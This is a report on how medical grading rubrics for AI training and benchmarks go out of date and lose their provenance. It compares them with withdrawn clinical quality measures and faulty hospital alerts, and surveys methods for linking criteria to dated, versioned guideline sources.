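The test reveals gaps in a rubric, but it relies on the existing criteria being right. If a rubric rewarded an outdated dose, changing the current dose in an answer to the outdated one would raise the score. The test would record only that the rubric had failed to penalise an error. It could not show that the rubric had rewarded the error because the rubric was out of date. Farrow and colleagues also cite a related audit by Dixit and Hosseini (2026), which applies a classification of rubric failures to clinical benchmarks. The original work on that classification found machine-written rubrics broad but imprecise, and human-written ones reliable but rigid.

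### How RaR-Medicine inherits the age of its answers

Physicians at least wrote HealthBench's criteria for the purpose, and in a known period. For RaR-Medicine, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the criteria from reference answers, to avoid the cost of human annotation. The 20,166 medical questions and their answers came from existing collections of reasoning problems, including SCP-116K and GeneralThought-430K. GPT-4o wrote about 155,000 criteria and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with 31% labelled essential. Half of the questions concern diagnosis. Another 26% concern treatment, or diagnosis together with management, and these are the most exposed to new trials and guidelines.

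Reference answers make the rubrics more useful. In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, a model trained with machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the rubric-writing model had seen reference answers and 32.0% if it had not. But any outdated advice in the answers also passes into the rubrics. Evidence may go from a trial to a guideline, a textbook or web page, a reference answer and finally GPT-4o before it becomes a criterion, and its date can be lost at any of these steps.

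The rubric for severely acidic blood, which takes its dose of sodium bicarbonate from the reference answer, shows this happening. The answer says the dose "aligns with safe clinical guidelines" without naming a guideline, an edition or a year, and GPT-4o dropped even that vague reference from the criterion on the dose. A design principle that Gunjal and colleagues adopted also encourages the loss. They wanted every criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader could apply it without outside context. That is sensible for grading, but it leaves later auditors with nothing to look up.

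Leaving out the reference answers would not solve the problem, because GPT-4o would then rely on its training data, and the criteria would be only as current as that data. Regenerating the rubrics with a newer model would help only if the reference answers were newer too. If the owner of a source collection corrects an answer, the criterion in RaR-Medicine does not change until someone regenerates the rubric.

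The bicarbonate rubric may contain a reversed sign like those in HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls so that a good answer meets them and gains points. This rubric's pitfall is worded the opposite way, so an answer meets it by failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. That wording works with the listed weight of −1, but one version of their training gave pitfalls a weight of +0.9, and a grader that took the pitfall literally would then reward the omission. Their published example from a companion science set has the expected wording, so this could be an isolated slip or a common one.

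### What the public releases record

The table sets out how six rubric sets were released. "Not established" means that the answer is unknown, not that it is no.

| Set | Released | Who or what wrote the criteria | Date or source for each criterion | Version numbers and change log | Corrections and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | May 2025 | 262 physicians | Neither; a criterion has text, points and an axis | Not established | Faults still present in the copy that Hisada and colleagues translated in 2026; still in use |
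| HealthBench Professional | April 2026 | Clinicians | Not established | Not established | No correction established; still in use in 2026 |
| RaR-Medicine | 2025 | GPT-4o, from reference answers | Neither in the published example | Not established | Not established |
| RubricHub | 2026 | Language models, from reference answers | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenRubrics | By 2026 | Language models, by contrasting answers | Not established | Not established | Not established |
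| ConRub-Med | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The evidence is firmest for HealthBench. The team used GPT-5.5 to translate the benchmark's criteria no earlier than April 2026, almost a year after its release, and the team's copy still contained the reversed signs and the unfinished sentence. OpenAI may have corrected some other criteria.

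The two machine-written sets in the middle of the table are likely to age differently. Farrow and colleagues used both methods to write rubrics for the same medical questions. RubricHub's method produced mostly criteria about specific facts (79%), which are more likely to become outdated as medicine changes. OpenRubrics' method produced more general criteria, so scoring with them depends on how current the grader's knowledge is. The RubricHub and OpenRubrics teams both report that training on their rubrics improved models' HealthBench scores, so errors in either set could affect a model's advice.

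A dataset without a version number can still have a recorded history. Gunjal and colleagues host RaR-Medicine on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, which records every change to a file. Hisada and colleagues could likewise identify the exact state of OpenAI's grading code by its commit identifier, the label that version-control software gives to each saved change. But a file history shows only that some text changed on a certain day, not whether the editor fixed a typing error or followed a new guideline, and a developer who downloaded the file earlier receives no notice.

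The JHealthBench-L release is more informative. Hisada and colleagues published the wording of every criterion at each stage, where it came from, and the physicians' reasons for changing it, so later reviewers can see which decisions to reopen. Med Evidence Bench goes further by attaching versioned sources to its criteria.

Withdrawal is harder than correction, because other people have already copied the criteria. HealthBench's licence allows anyone to modify and redistribute it. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its questions, and Hisada and colleagues published a Japanese translation that deliberately keeps the original faults for comparison. If OpenAI deleted a criterion, their copies would still contain it. HealthBench includes a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether the benchmark has leaked into a model's training data. The string can help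 trace copies, but it doesn't show which criteria are still valid.

Cost does not fully explain the lack of checks. Hisada and colleagues planned for 60 minutes of physicians' time per conversation, 30 to create the Japanese version and 15 for each of two reviewers, and paid about 860,000 yen for 80 conversations. At 15 minutes per conversation, one physician could read the rubrics for all 5,000 HealthBench conversations in 1,250 hours, which is less than a year's work. RaR-Medicine would take about 5,000 hours. These are rough figures for a single pass, and looking up the current guideline for each clinical criterion would add time. Even so, the expense would be small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

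### Private rubric sets

Companies also write rubrics that they do not release. It is unclear whether any laboratory has published how many private medical criteria it has, who wrote them or when anyone last reviewed them.

Little information is available on medical training data in general. Kaul and Khurshid compiled a table of about 20 medical models and seven kinds of data, such as exam questions, guidelines and patient records. Sometimes the developers had named the kind of data, and sometimes Kaul and Khurshid had to assume it was included because the model had trained on a large part of the web. They add that for some models the boundary between training data and material the model looks up when answering is unclear. Rubrics are not one of the seven kinds. Their omission shows how coarse the available descriptions are, but it does not show that companies disclose nothing about rubrics,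 because Kaul and Khurshid were not studying them.

Private rubric datasets could be better maintained than public ones, because a company can correct its own criteria and train on the new version the same day without notifying anyone. It could also leave thousands of criteria unchanged for years.

### Two benchmarks that developers corrected or dropped

Developers of other AI benchmarks have shown that public corrections are possible. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a model's code is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct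 solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, instead of dropping it. The second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. With the new version label, readers can tell that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

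Both corrections were easier than they would be in medicine. A programmer can run a rejected solution and see that it works, and a mathematician can prove that an answer is wrong, but a medical auditor often has to choose between guidelines. A corrected medical criterion can also go out of date again, unlike a corrected mathematical answer.

The way OpenAI chose its 138 tasks would also work less well for finding out-of-date criteria. A faulty programming test makes good models fail, so auditors can look for faulty tests among the tasks those models fail. Auditors can find an out-of-date criterion this way only if the models still give the current advice, and training on that criterion makes them less likely to.

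## How has medicine withdrawn rules that doctors were paid or prompted to follow?

Medicine tied rewards to fixed standards of care long before developers wrote rubrics. A quality measure is a rule for scoring doctors or hospitals, for example by the share of their diabetic patients whose blood sugar is below a set level. Governments and insurers use the scores to adjust payments or publish rankings. Esposito, Selker and Salem (2015), in *Quantity Over Quality*, point out that a guideline is only a recommendation, whereas a measure affects a hospital's income and reputation. Hospitals also build rules into their software, which alerts doctors when, say, a patient is due for a test.

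Rules that doctors are paid or prompted to follow, like rubric criteria, stay the same until somebody edits them. In the best-documented case, official recommendations took five to six years to change after a large trial found that the recommended practice increased deaths.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial of the drugs in high-risk patients having blood vessel surgery. The team stopped the trial early, reporting an overwhelming gain in survival. In 2001 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) ranked giving beta-blockers around the time of surgery as the second-best practice for preventing surgical deaths, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. The National Quality Forum, which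 endorsed measures for use nationwide, added the drugs to its list of 30 safe practices, and other bodies made them a quality measure.

According to the *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology*, three later randomized trials, in 2005 and 2006, found that beta-blockers gave no protection to patients at low or intermediate risk. The American heart societies still recommended the drugs in 2007. *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery* traces that recommendation to retrospective analyses and two small trials. In the 2008 POISE trial, researchers gave 8,351 patients either the beta-blocker metoprolol or a placebo. Patients on metoprolol had fewer heart attacks, but more of them had strokes and more died.

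According to Esposito and colleagues, both the European and the American guidelines kept recommending beta-blockers after POISE, and the European guidelines gave them their strongest rating. In 2012 the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands reported scientific misconduct in the DECREASE trials. In 2013 a meta-analysis of more than 10,000 randomized patients found that starting beta-blockers before surgery raised mortality. AHRQ revised its advice that year, and in 2014 the European society recommended against starting the drugs before low- and intermediate-risk operations. An auditor who compared the measure with guidelines in 2010 would have found no conflict, because the guidelines contained the same error.

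The harm from the measure itself is uncertain. The POISE trial tested metoprolol's effects on patients. Esposito and colleagues say only that the measure may have increased deaths, and do not estimate how many people received beta-blockers because hospitals were scored on it.

The evidence did not justify a ban either. AHRQ's revised advice was that beta-blockers should not count as a safe practice for all surgical patients. In an observational study of more than 780,000 patients, described in the Brazilian guideline, high-risk patients on beta-blockers had lower mortality, while low-risk patients did not benefit and may have been harmed. Brazil's later guideline, *Diretriz de Avaliação Cardiovascular Perioperatória da Sociedade Brasileira de Cardiologia* (2024), still calls the subject controversial. It reports the main criticism of POISE, that patients started metoprolol only two to four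 hours before surgery, at up to 400 mg a day, a dose doctors seldom use. A rubric criterion that deducted points for any use of beta-blockers around surgery would therefore be as crude as the old measure.

### Blood sugar targets

Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which scores American health plans, approved a measure for use in 2007 that counted patients with an HbA1c below 7%.

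ACCORD, a trial of 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, soon cast doubt on low blood sugar targets. *Baseline comparison of three health utility measures and the feeling thermometer* reports that researchers stopped the intensive treatment in February 2008 because of higher mortality. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports 257 deaths among patients aiming for an HbA1c below 6% and 203 among those aiming for 7.0% to 7.9%. With about 5,100 people in each group, that is roughly one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively.

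ACCORD did not test the 7% target, which lies between the two groups' goals. Its participants were also at unusually high risk, since 35% had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. But the measure applied the same target to many kinds of patient, so a doctor got the same credit for bringing a 62-year-old with heart disease below 7% on several drugs as for bringing a healthier patient below 7% on one.

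*Assessment of the relationship between diabetes treatment intensification and quality measure performance* reports that by 2018 NCQA's general threshold for good control was 8%, and that anything above 9% was classed as poor. NCQA therefore changed the threshold at some point in the ten years after ACCORD's intensive treatment ended. A copy of the measure lasted longer in Israel, where the national quality programme kept using the 7% target into the 2010s, according to *Defining and measuring population health quality of outpatient diabetes care in Israel*. Other groups' copies of HealthBench could likewise stay in use after the original is corrected.

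Another blood sugar rule spread beyond the patients in its trial. In 2001 a randomized trial in a surgical intensive care unit found fewer deaths when staff kept blood sugar low with insulin. On that evidence, a national programme for improving surgical care adopted this tight control as a measure, and hospitals began to apply it in non-surgical units too. Professional societies endorsed tight control for critically ill patients in 2007 and 2008, citing top-grade evidence. In 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial, which enrolled both surgical and non-surgical patients, found more deaths and more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar with tight control. The American College of Physicians advised against the practice in 2011.

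### Antibiotics within four hours

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, scored them on whether pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. It extended the limit to six hours in the late 2000s. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* notes that little evidence supported any specific limit. Esposito and colleagues cite a 2008 appraisal that found no association between early antibiotics and patient outcomes.

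Antibiotic timing is hard to study because it depends on the patient. In the emergency department in the pneumonia study, the sickest patients seemed to get antibiotics soonest because their illness was easy to recognise. Delays were more common when symptoms were unusual or the department was crowded. A hospital could therefore raise its score by treating patients before anyone was sure they had pneumonia. This incentive to overtreat does not show how often hospitals did so.

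Newer measures address overuse directly. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* tested two of them on patients with uncomplicated pneumonia at two academic centres and 109 veterans' healthcare systems. Depending on the hospital, 40% to 55% of eligible patients had antibiotics for more than five days without good reason, and 17% to 56% received unnecessarily broad drugs at the start. These figures cover the length and choice of treatment, so they are not evidence that the four-hour limit on starting antibiotics caused overuse. They do suggest that the limit measured only part of good care, and perhaps not the part that most needed attention.

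### What happened when British practices lost the payments

The best evidence on withdrawing a reward comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which has paid British general practices for meeting clinical indicators since 2004 and stopped paying for some of them in 2014. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin and colleagues (2018) tracked 12 of these indicators and six for which payment continued, using electronic records from 2010 to 2017 for 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. They ran an interrupted time series, which compares performance after a change with what the earlier trend would have predicted.

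In the first year, documented care fell on all 12 indicators that no longer earned money and changed little on the six that still did. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell the most, by 62.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 59.0 to 65.6). Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and cholesterol control in patients with heart disease fell by 10.7.

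Some doctors may have kept giving lifestyle advice but stopped recording it. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so changes in record-keeping cannot easily explain the falls in indicators based on them. Minchin and colleagues conclude that removing payments probably changed both the records and the care. All 12 indicators were still significantly lower after three years, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

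Earlier removals had much less effect. Average performance was generally stable after the scheme stopped paying for eight other indicators, two in 2006 and six in 2011. Overlapping payments may explain some of the difference. In 2011, practices lost the payment for measuring cholesterol in heart patients, but until 2014 they could still earn money for controlling it, which required the same test. Rubrics contain similar overlaps, so deleting an out-of-date criterion may change little if another still rewards the same advice.

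Controlling cholesterol in heart disease was still good care, so the 12 indicators were not medical reversals and the falls were mostly a loss. A similar fall in a harmful practice would be welcome, and it would happen without penalising the old behaviour.

### Re-endorsement and the fields of a software rule

The National Quality Forum normally reviewed its endorsed measures every three years and could review one sooner if the evidence changed. Reviewers may have conflicts of interest, however. Esposito and colleagues mention allegations that a member of the Forum received more than $11 million to endorse measures that would benefit his sponsor.

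Software rules can carry their own maintenance records. The Arden Syntax, a standard language for such rules, divides them into modules that each contain enough medical knowledge for a single decision, so a module is comparable in scope to a rubric criterion. HL7, which maintains the standard, explains in *Arden Syntax:Implementation Guide:Syntax Description* that one group of fields is for upkeep and change control and another is for explanation and links to the literature. Medexter's *Arden Syntax overview*, teaching material from a software company, defines several of the fields, and HL7's *Arden Syntax 2.10 draft 2014 03 18* (2014) marks which fields a module must have.

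| Field | What it records | In the 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The revision number of the rule | Required |
| Institution | The organisation that created or adopted it | Required |
| Author | The person who wrote or implemented it | Required |
| Specialist | The medical expert responsible for its content | Required |
| Date | When somebody created or last updated it | Required |
| Validation | Whether it is in use, under test or expired | Required |
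| Purpose | Why it exists | Required |
| Citations | The literature behind it | Optional |

HealthBench criteria have none of these fields. The separate entries for author and specialist are useful because a programmer who can repair a rule may not be able to judge whether its medical content is current. However, citations are optional, so a module can list its owner without listing its evidence. The single date, like a file history, does not show whether someone corrected a spelling or changed the advice.

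### Alerts that failed unnoticed

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had built its own records system. One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that often damages the thyroid. In November 2009 somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 without updating the alert. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell too slowly for anyone to notice. In February 2013 one of the researchers found the fault by chance while demonstrating the system. By extrapolating from normal periods, the team estimated that 9,774 alerts were missing, or 29% of the expected total.

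An alert for lead testing in two-year-olds stopped for 850 days. Somebody had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by mistake, and left their values blank, so the rule could never apply. Staff were supposed to record every change and the reason for it, but their log had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log was also faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

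Users quickly reported the false alerts. After one software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. Missing alerts are much harder to spot because the doctor sees nothing unusual.

Similar faults occurred outside Boston. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017) attributed all the malfunctions it found in a commercial system to errors in managing the rules. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American sites. Users had reported 37 of them, and staff had found 17 by examining how often alerts appeared. In 31 cases the alert had worked at first and failed later. One hospital depended on a member of staff to switch on its flu vaccine reminder each autumn. In two separate years that person was on leave, nobody covered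 for them, and the reminder never appeared.

None of the ten causes in that study's classification is a change in medical advice. The researchers defined a malfunction as an alert that does not work as designed or expected, so an alert that correctly applies a superseded guideline may not count as one. A hospital can therefore be good at checking that its software works while neglecting to check that the medical content is current. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, by a team at the Mayo Clinic, uses a broader definition that includes incorrect medical content, and it lists changes in clinical recommendations among the causes.

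### Doctors can refuse a rule

Clinicians override many alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings of very severe drug interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides suggested a change in only 3.2%, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. Some warnings were false alarms because the rules did not take account of the patient's test results.

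Refusals also help hospitals find bad rules. In the collection of 68 faulty alerts, staff found five by reading doctors' reasons for overriding them. A model in training has no equivalent way to refuse, so the developer gets no complaint about an out-of-date criterion.

Payment is also only one influence on doctors, alongside their medical training, their colleagues and their patients. A doctor who thinks a beta-blocker is dangerous for a particular patient can accept a lower score, but a rubric reward changes the model itself, including the judgement it would need to recognise a bad criterion.

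The British results are a poor guide to what happens when developers delete a criterion. Medical practices seem to have needed continuing payment to keep up some of their work, so removing a harmful quality measure may be enough to make doctors stop following it. A model keeps its habit after the criterion is deleted, so the developer may still have to train it out.

Correcting the beta-blocker advice required several professional bodies to change their positions and thousands of doctors to change their habits. Rewriting a criterion is easier, because a developer can do it in its own dataset in an afternoon if somebody has noticed the new evidence and knows which criteria depend on the old evidence.

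## How can rubric criteria be kept up to date?

Most medical rubrics give no date or source for their criteria, so it is hard to tell which ones a change in medical advice affects. Researchers have built or proposed ways to link each criterion to a dated source, tie the reward to particular guideline versions, regenerate criteria when a source changes, and have the grader look up current guidance as it grades.

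### Linking criteria to dated sources

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language test with 1,536 questions and 6,411 criteria. The questions are multiple-choice items on guidelines, short written cases and real laboratory reports. Physicians linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to an evidence record. Each record gives the source document's issuing organisation, title, year and version, along with the passage that supports the claim. All the evidence comes from a fixed collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks.

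The physicians checked the criteria with software built around a language model, in a repeated loop:

1. A physician submits a case, its criteria and the evidence for them.
2. The software splits the material into single medical claims, searches the collection for passages on each claim, and rechecks calculations, units and thresholds.
3. It compares the patient with the conditions under which each passage applies, such as age, illness, type of test and country.
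4. It gives each criterion one of three verdicts, with the evidence for that verdict.
5. Physicians review every finding, revise the criteria and submit them again, until they can confirm that each criterion has complete and applicable evidence.

The verdicts are "verified", "insufficient evidence" and "applicability mismatch". "Applicability mismatch" means that the passage is genuine but concerns a different kind of patient, test or place. An automatic check that looks only for a supporting quotation, like the one in *Position*, can miss this mismatch. For example, the 2018 statin passage supported the drug but did not apply to a 37-year-old.

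Of the fourteen clinicians who took part, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three others ran the audits, two settled disputes and two advised on scope. The software could not accept or reject a criterion itself, and a physician with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion took no part in the final decision on it.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the software's verdicts were wrong. The software also used the same language model, gpt-oss-120b, that later graded the answers. If that model misreads a guideline, the same mistake could pass the audit and then affect the scores.

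The links make it possible to re-audit the criteria but do not keep them current by themselves. The team froze all the criteria on 1 May 2026. At the rough rate of 2% to 8% of items a year derived earlier from BMJ Best Practice, about 50 to 210 of the 6,411 would be out of date five months later. The true number is probably lower, because many criteria only ask whether an answer read a laboratory report correctly. After a guideline revision, a developer could list every criterion that cites the old version and send back for review those whose supporting passage had changed. Zhao and colleagues point out this use but have not yet evaluated it across successive versions.

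The wording of criteria can also create needless work. In the laboratory cases, 734 criteria on matching the case to evidence require an answer to state the relevant rule and name a source for it. If such a criterion named a particular edition, it would need updating with every new edition, even if the advice stayed the same. Keeping the edition in the record instead of the criterion avoids this.

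### A sample record

The evidence records identify the source but not who is responsible for the criterion, when someone last checked it or whether it is still in use. The fields that the Arden Syntax requires for hospital software rules would supply most of this missing information. The invented record below combines both sets of fields for the 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension whose treatment changed when the American societies lowered their risk threshold.

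| Field | Entry | Among the fields that Zhao and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "Recommends starting a blood-pressure medicine as well as lifestyle changes" | Yes |
| Points | +8 | Yes |
| Medical claim | Adults with stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5% or more should start medication | Yes |
| Source and version | American heart societies' guideline on high blood pressure, 2025 edition | Yes |
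| Source passage | The recommendation on when to start medication, copied word for word | Yes |
| Conditions | Blood pressure 130–139 over 80–89; risk calculated with the PREVENT calculator; United States | Yes |
| Strength and certainty | The guideline's own ratings, in two separate entries | Yes |
| Owner | A named hypertension specialist, with a named deputy | No |
| Last checked | 1 October 2026 | No |
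| Next review | 1 April 2027, or as soon as the guideline or the calculator changes | No |
| Status | Active | No |
| Replaces | "Advises lifestyle changes without medication", withdrawn because the threshold fell from 10% to 7.5% | No |

The status field is useful only if the training software reads it. When an owner changes a criterion from "active" to "suspended", the software should leave its points out of both the answer's total and the maximum. The criterion then has no effect on training, but its record remains for the physician who has to decide what should replace it.

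Developers could also have the software suspend any criterion whose review date has passed. If an owner left and nobody took over, their criteria would eventually be suspended instead of continuing to reward old advice. But a neglected rubric would gradually lose its specific criteria on drugs and doses, which best separate good answers from bad.

### Tying the reward to guideline versions

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench relies on expert opinion, which can build in regional bias and the habits of individual clinicians. They propose basing the reward on rubrics linked to version-controlled guidelines, so that developers can tell which text a score depends on. They would weight the score by the strength of the evidence, using GRADE ratings. Their plan also includes feedback from patients' later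 outcomes and "contextual override logic", presumably so that a model can depart from a guideline where a clinic lacks the recommended drug.

Mutisya and colleagues call this a roadmap. It is unclear whether anyone has since trained a model on such a reward.

Weighting criteria by evidence would probably do less than it seems. Suppose the developer of the choking rubric halves the 7 points for beginning with abdominal thrusts because no randomized trial supports that advice. An answer with the current advice then scores 8/11.5, or 0.70, instead of 0.53, while the old advice still scores 1.00. But if the answers in a group differ only in their first-aid advice, halving the points doesn't change the GRPO update, because the update doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

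Weighting criteria strictly by certainty of evidence would also reduce the points for calling the emergency services, since researchers are unlikely to run a trial that withholds ambulances from half of the choking patients. If the developer halves the points for all three criteria, every score returns to its original value, because the maximum halves too. A panel can make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence when the advice is essential, so a reward based on the strength of a recommendation would probably work better than one based on certainty alone. Neither weighting would reliably identify out-of-date criteria, because studies disagree on whether well-supported recommendations last longer.

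The version control is the more useful half of the proposal, because a developer who knows that a criterion came from the 2017 edition can suspend it when the next edition appears, without having to estimate how trustworthy it is.

### Regenerating criteria when a source changes

The pipeline that Bergamaschi and colleagues built for BMJ Best Practice starts from changes in a source rather than from existing criteria. A language model compares two editions of a monograph and, for each difference it finds, copies an exact quotation from both. A separate check rejects a difference if the old edition already gave the same advice in another section, or if the difference's confidence score is below 4 out of 5.

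For each remaining difference, the model writes a case in which the patient's care depends on it. If a threshold has moved, the patient's result falls between the old and new values, which is why the man with high blood pressure has a risk of 8.4%. The reference answer gives the current recommendation and lists the old one as something to avoid.

A good way to rewrite a criterion is to reward the current advice and penalize the old advice. In the choking rubric, a developer could give 7 points for beginning with back blows and deduct 7 for beginning with thrusts. If the answers met all the other criteria, one with the current advice would score 15/15, one with no first aid 8/15 and one with the old advice 1/15. Without the penalty, the last two would both score 8/15. The penalty is justified only if the old advice is now wrong, rather than just second best.

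The pipeline also guards against outdated knowledge in the language model. When it extracts recommendations from a monograph, a checking step treats any drug, dose or test that isn't in the monograph as an error, even if it is medically correct. RaR-Medicine had no comparable safeguard, so outdated information from GPT-4o's training could enter a criterion.

However, the pipeline produces new test questions and does not repair old rubrics. To use it for repair, a developer would have to match each superseded quotation with the criteria that depend on it. This is a simple search if every criterion is recorded with its source passage. Otherwise, a model would have to compare each change with tens of thousands of criteria. BMJ's licence also prevents the release of the scenarios.

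*GAPS* rebuilds the whole rubric from a guideline. Its pipeline starts with one guideline, in this case an American one on lung cancer, and follows its references back three steps. It then freezes that set of documents and records how it reached each one. To write a rubric, a language model turns the question into a search that specifies the patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomized trials and observational studies, and broadens the search if it finds too little. It then writes the criteria and records their citations. The released set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, about 18 per question.

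Updating the set would mean running the pipeline again on the new edition of the guideline. This gives every criterion a known date, but that date cannot be later than the guideline's. The pipeline deliberately leaves out later papers that cite the guideline, so a trial that contradicts it cannot affect the rubric until the guideline panel responds. For beta-blockers before surgery, the panel's response took five to six years.

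*GAPS* also reuses each rubric for several versions of the same question, for example with vague wording or irrelevant details added. Correcting the rubric once therefore corrects it for every version, but an unnoticed out-of-date criterion will mistrain a model on all of them.

Comparing guideline editions can reveal outdated knowledge that a test on current guidelines can easily miss, because a general test will contain few questions on recent changes. Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on 319 multiple-choice questions, and every model answered at least 311 correctly, although the wrong options included outdated recommendations. Guan and colleagues built their questions only from advice that had changed, and GPT-5 chose the superseded option 15% of the time. The two tests also differ in other ways, including the models and the language.

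### Letting the grader look up current guidance

A grader with access to current guidelines could ignore an out-of-date criterion, or replace it with a general one such as "follows current guidelines" and look up the details. It is unclear how accurately graders do this. The errors made by models that looked up guidance to answer questions, and by graders that already had the correct reference, give some idea of what to expect.

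The first difficulty is finding the right document. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five monographs from a list of 354 titles. Its choices included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of questions about which illness a patient might have. Grading should usually be closer to the treatment questions, because the question or answer being graded often names the illness.

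Even with the right document, a model can apply the wrong part of it. Gemini 3.8 Flash departed from the reference care in 7.6% of its plans when it had the full monograph, and in 3.8% when it had only the relevant section. In one case, a patient with back pain had measurable foot weakness, which called for an immediate MRI scan. With the full monograph, the model usually postponed the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated pain lasting less than six weeks. A grader that made this mistake would take points from an answer that correctly ordered the scan at once.

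Then the grader has to judge the answer itself. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave their grader the reference answer and compared its ratings of 200 management plans with physicians' ratings, which matched exactly on 89% of the plans. But the grader gave its top rating to 13 of the 42 plans (31%) that physicians found fault with. It marked down only 8 of the 158 plans that physicians considered fully acceptable. The true error rates may be higher, since the team adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 plans, and the physicians had seen an earlier version of its ratings before giving their own.

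Zhao and colleagues found that their grader agreed with physicians overall about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The grader and the physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the right rule to the patient. The physicians also disagreed most with one another about this, with kappa scores (agreement beyond chance) between 0.48 and 0.69. A grader that looks up guidance would have to make this judgement for every answer, whereas a written criterion settles part of it in advance.

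Looking things up during training also makes the reward unstable, because two identical answers could get different scores if a search returned different pages. A developer could prevent this by searching once for each question and storing the result. A run on 4,000 questions would then need only 4,000 searches, however many answers the model wrote. But the stored results would go out of date and need updating, so the developer would end up with the equivalent of linked criteria after more work. Looking up guidance may be more useful in an audit, where a physician can check what the software found before it affects a score.

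### Dynamic rubrics

Reinforcement learning papers also describe "dynamic rubrics", such as EvoRubrics, MetaRubric and AMARIS, which change the criteria as the model improves. Early in training, a criterion such as "tells the user to call the emergency services" separates good answers from bad. Once every answer meets it, the criterion no longer affects the advantages, and new or harder criteria can give the model more to learn.

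These methods update criteria in response to changes in the model's answers, so a guideline revision would not trigger an update. The new criteria are also limited to what their writer knows, so a language model without access to current guidelines may write criteria that repeat superseded advice.

Some dynamic methods could even preserve an out-of-date criterion. If a method keeps the criteria that best separate a group of answers, it will favor a criterion that rewards thrusts first as long as half of the answers begin with back blows. A corrected criterion would separate the same answers equally well in the opposite direction, so the scores can't show which of the two is right.

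A developer could combine both kinds of updating by using dynamic methods to choose among criteria that physicians have approved and dated. The training software would need to log which criteria were in use at each stage. Otherwise nobody could later tell whether a withdrawn criterion had influenced the model.

### Costs of updating

Automatic checking saves physicians' time but produces false alarms. *Position* assumes an error rate of at most 3% for its automatic comparison of criteria with guidelines. Suppose that 5% of HealthBench's 49,184 question-specific criteria, or about 2,460, are out of date, and that an audit misses 3% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones. The audit would correctly flag about 2,390 criteria and wrongly flag about 1,400, so 37% of its flags would be mistaken. If only 2% of the criteria were out of date, about 60% of the flags would be mistaken.

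The audit would still be worthwhile. If a physician needed 10 minutes to look up the evidence on each criterion, checking the 3,790 or so flagged ones would take about 630 hours, compared with about 8,200 hours for all of them. The false alarms are a reason not to let the software delete criteria without review. Physicians also need to check some of the unflagged criteria to estimate how many faults the audit misses.

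Updating criteria also means that old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues fixed their questions, criteria and grading method before testing any model, so all ten models faced the same test. If a later release replaced criteria worth 5% of the available points, the same answers could score up to five points higher or lower on a 100-point scale. A smaller difference between models tested on different releases could therefore come from the update alone. Rebuilding a whole rubric disrupts comparison more than repairing a few criteria, because the grader in Hisada and colleagues' tests changed its verdict more often on reworded criteria than on unchanged ones.

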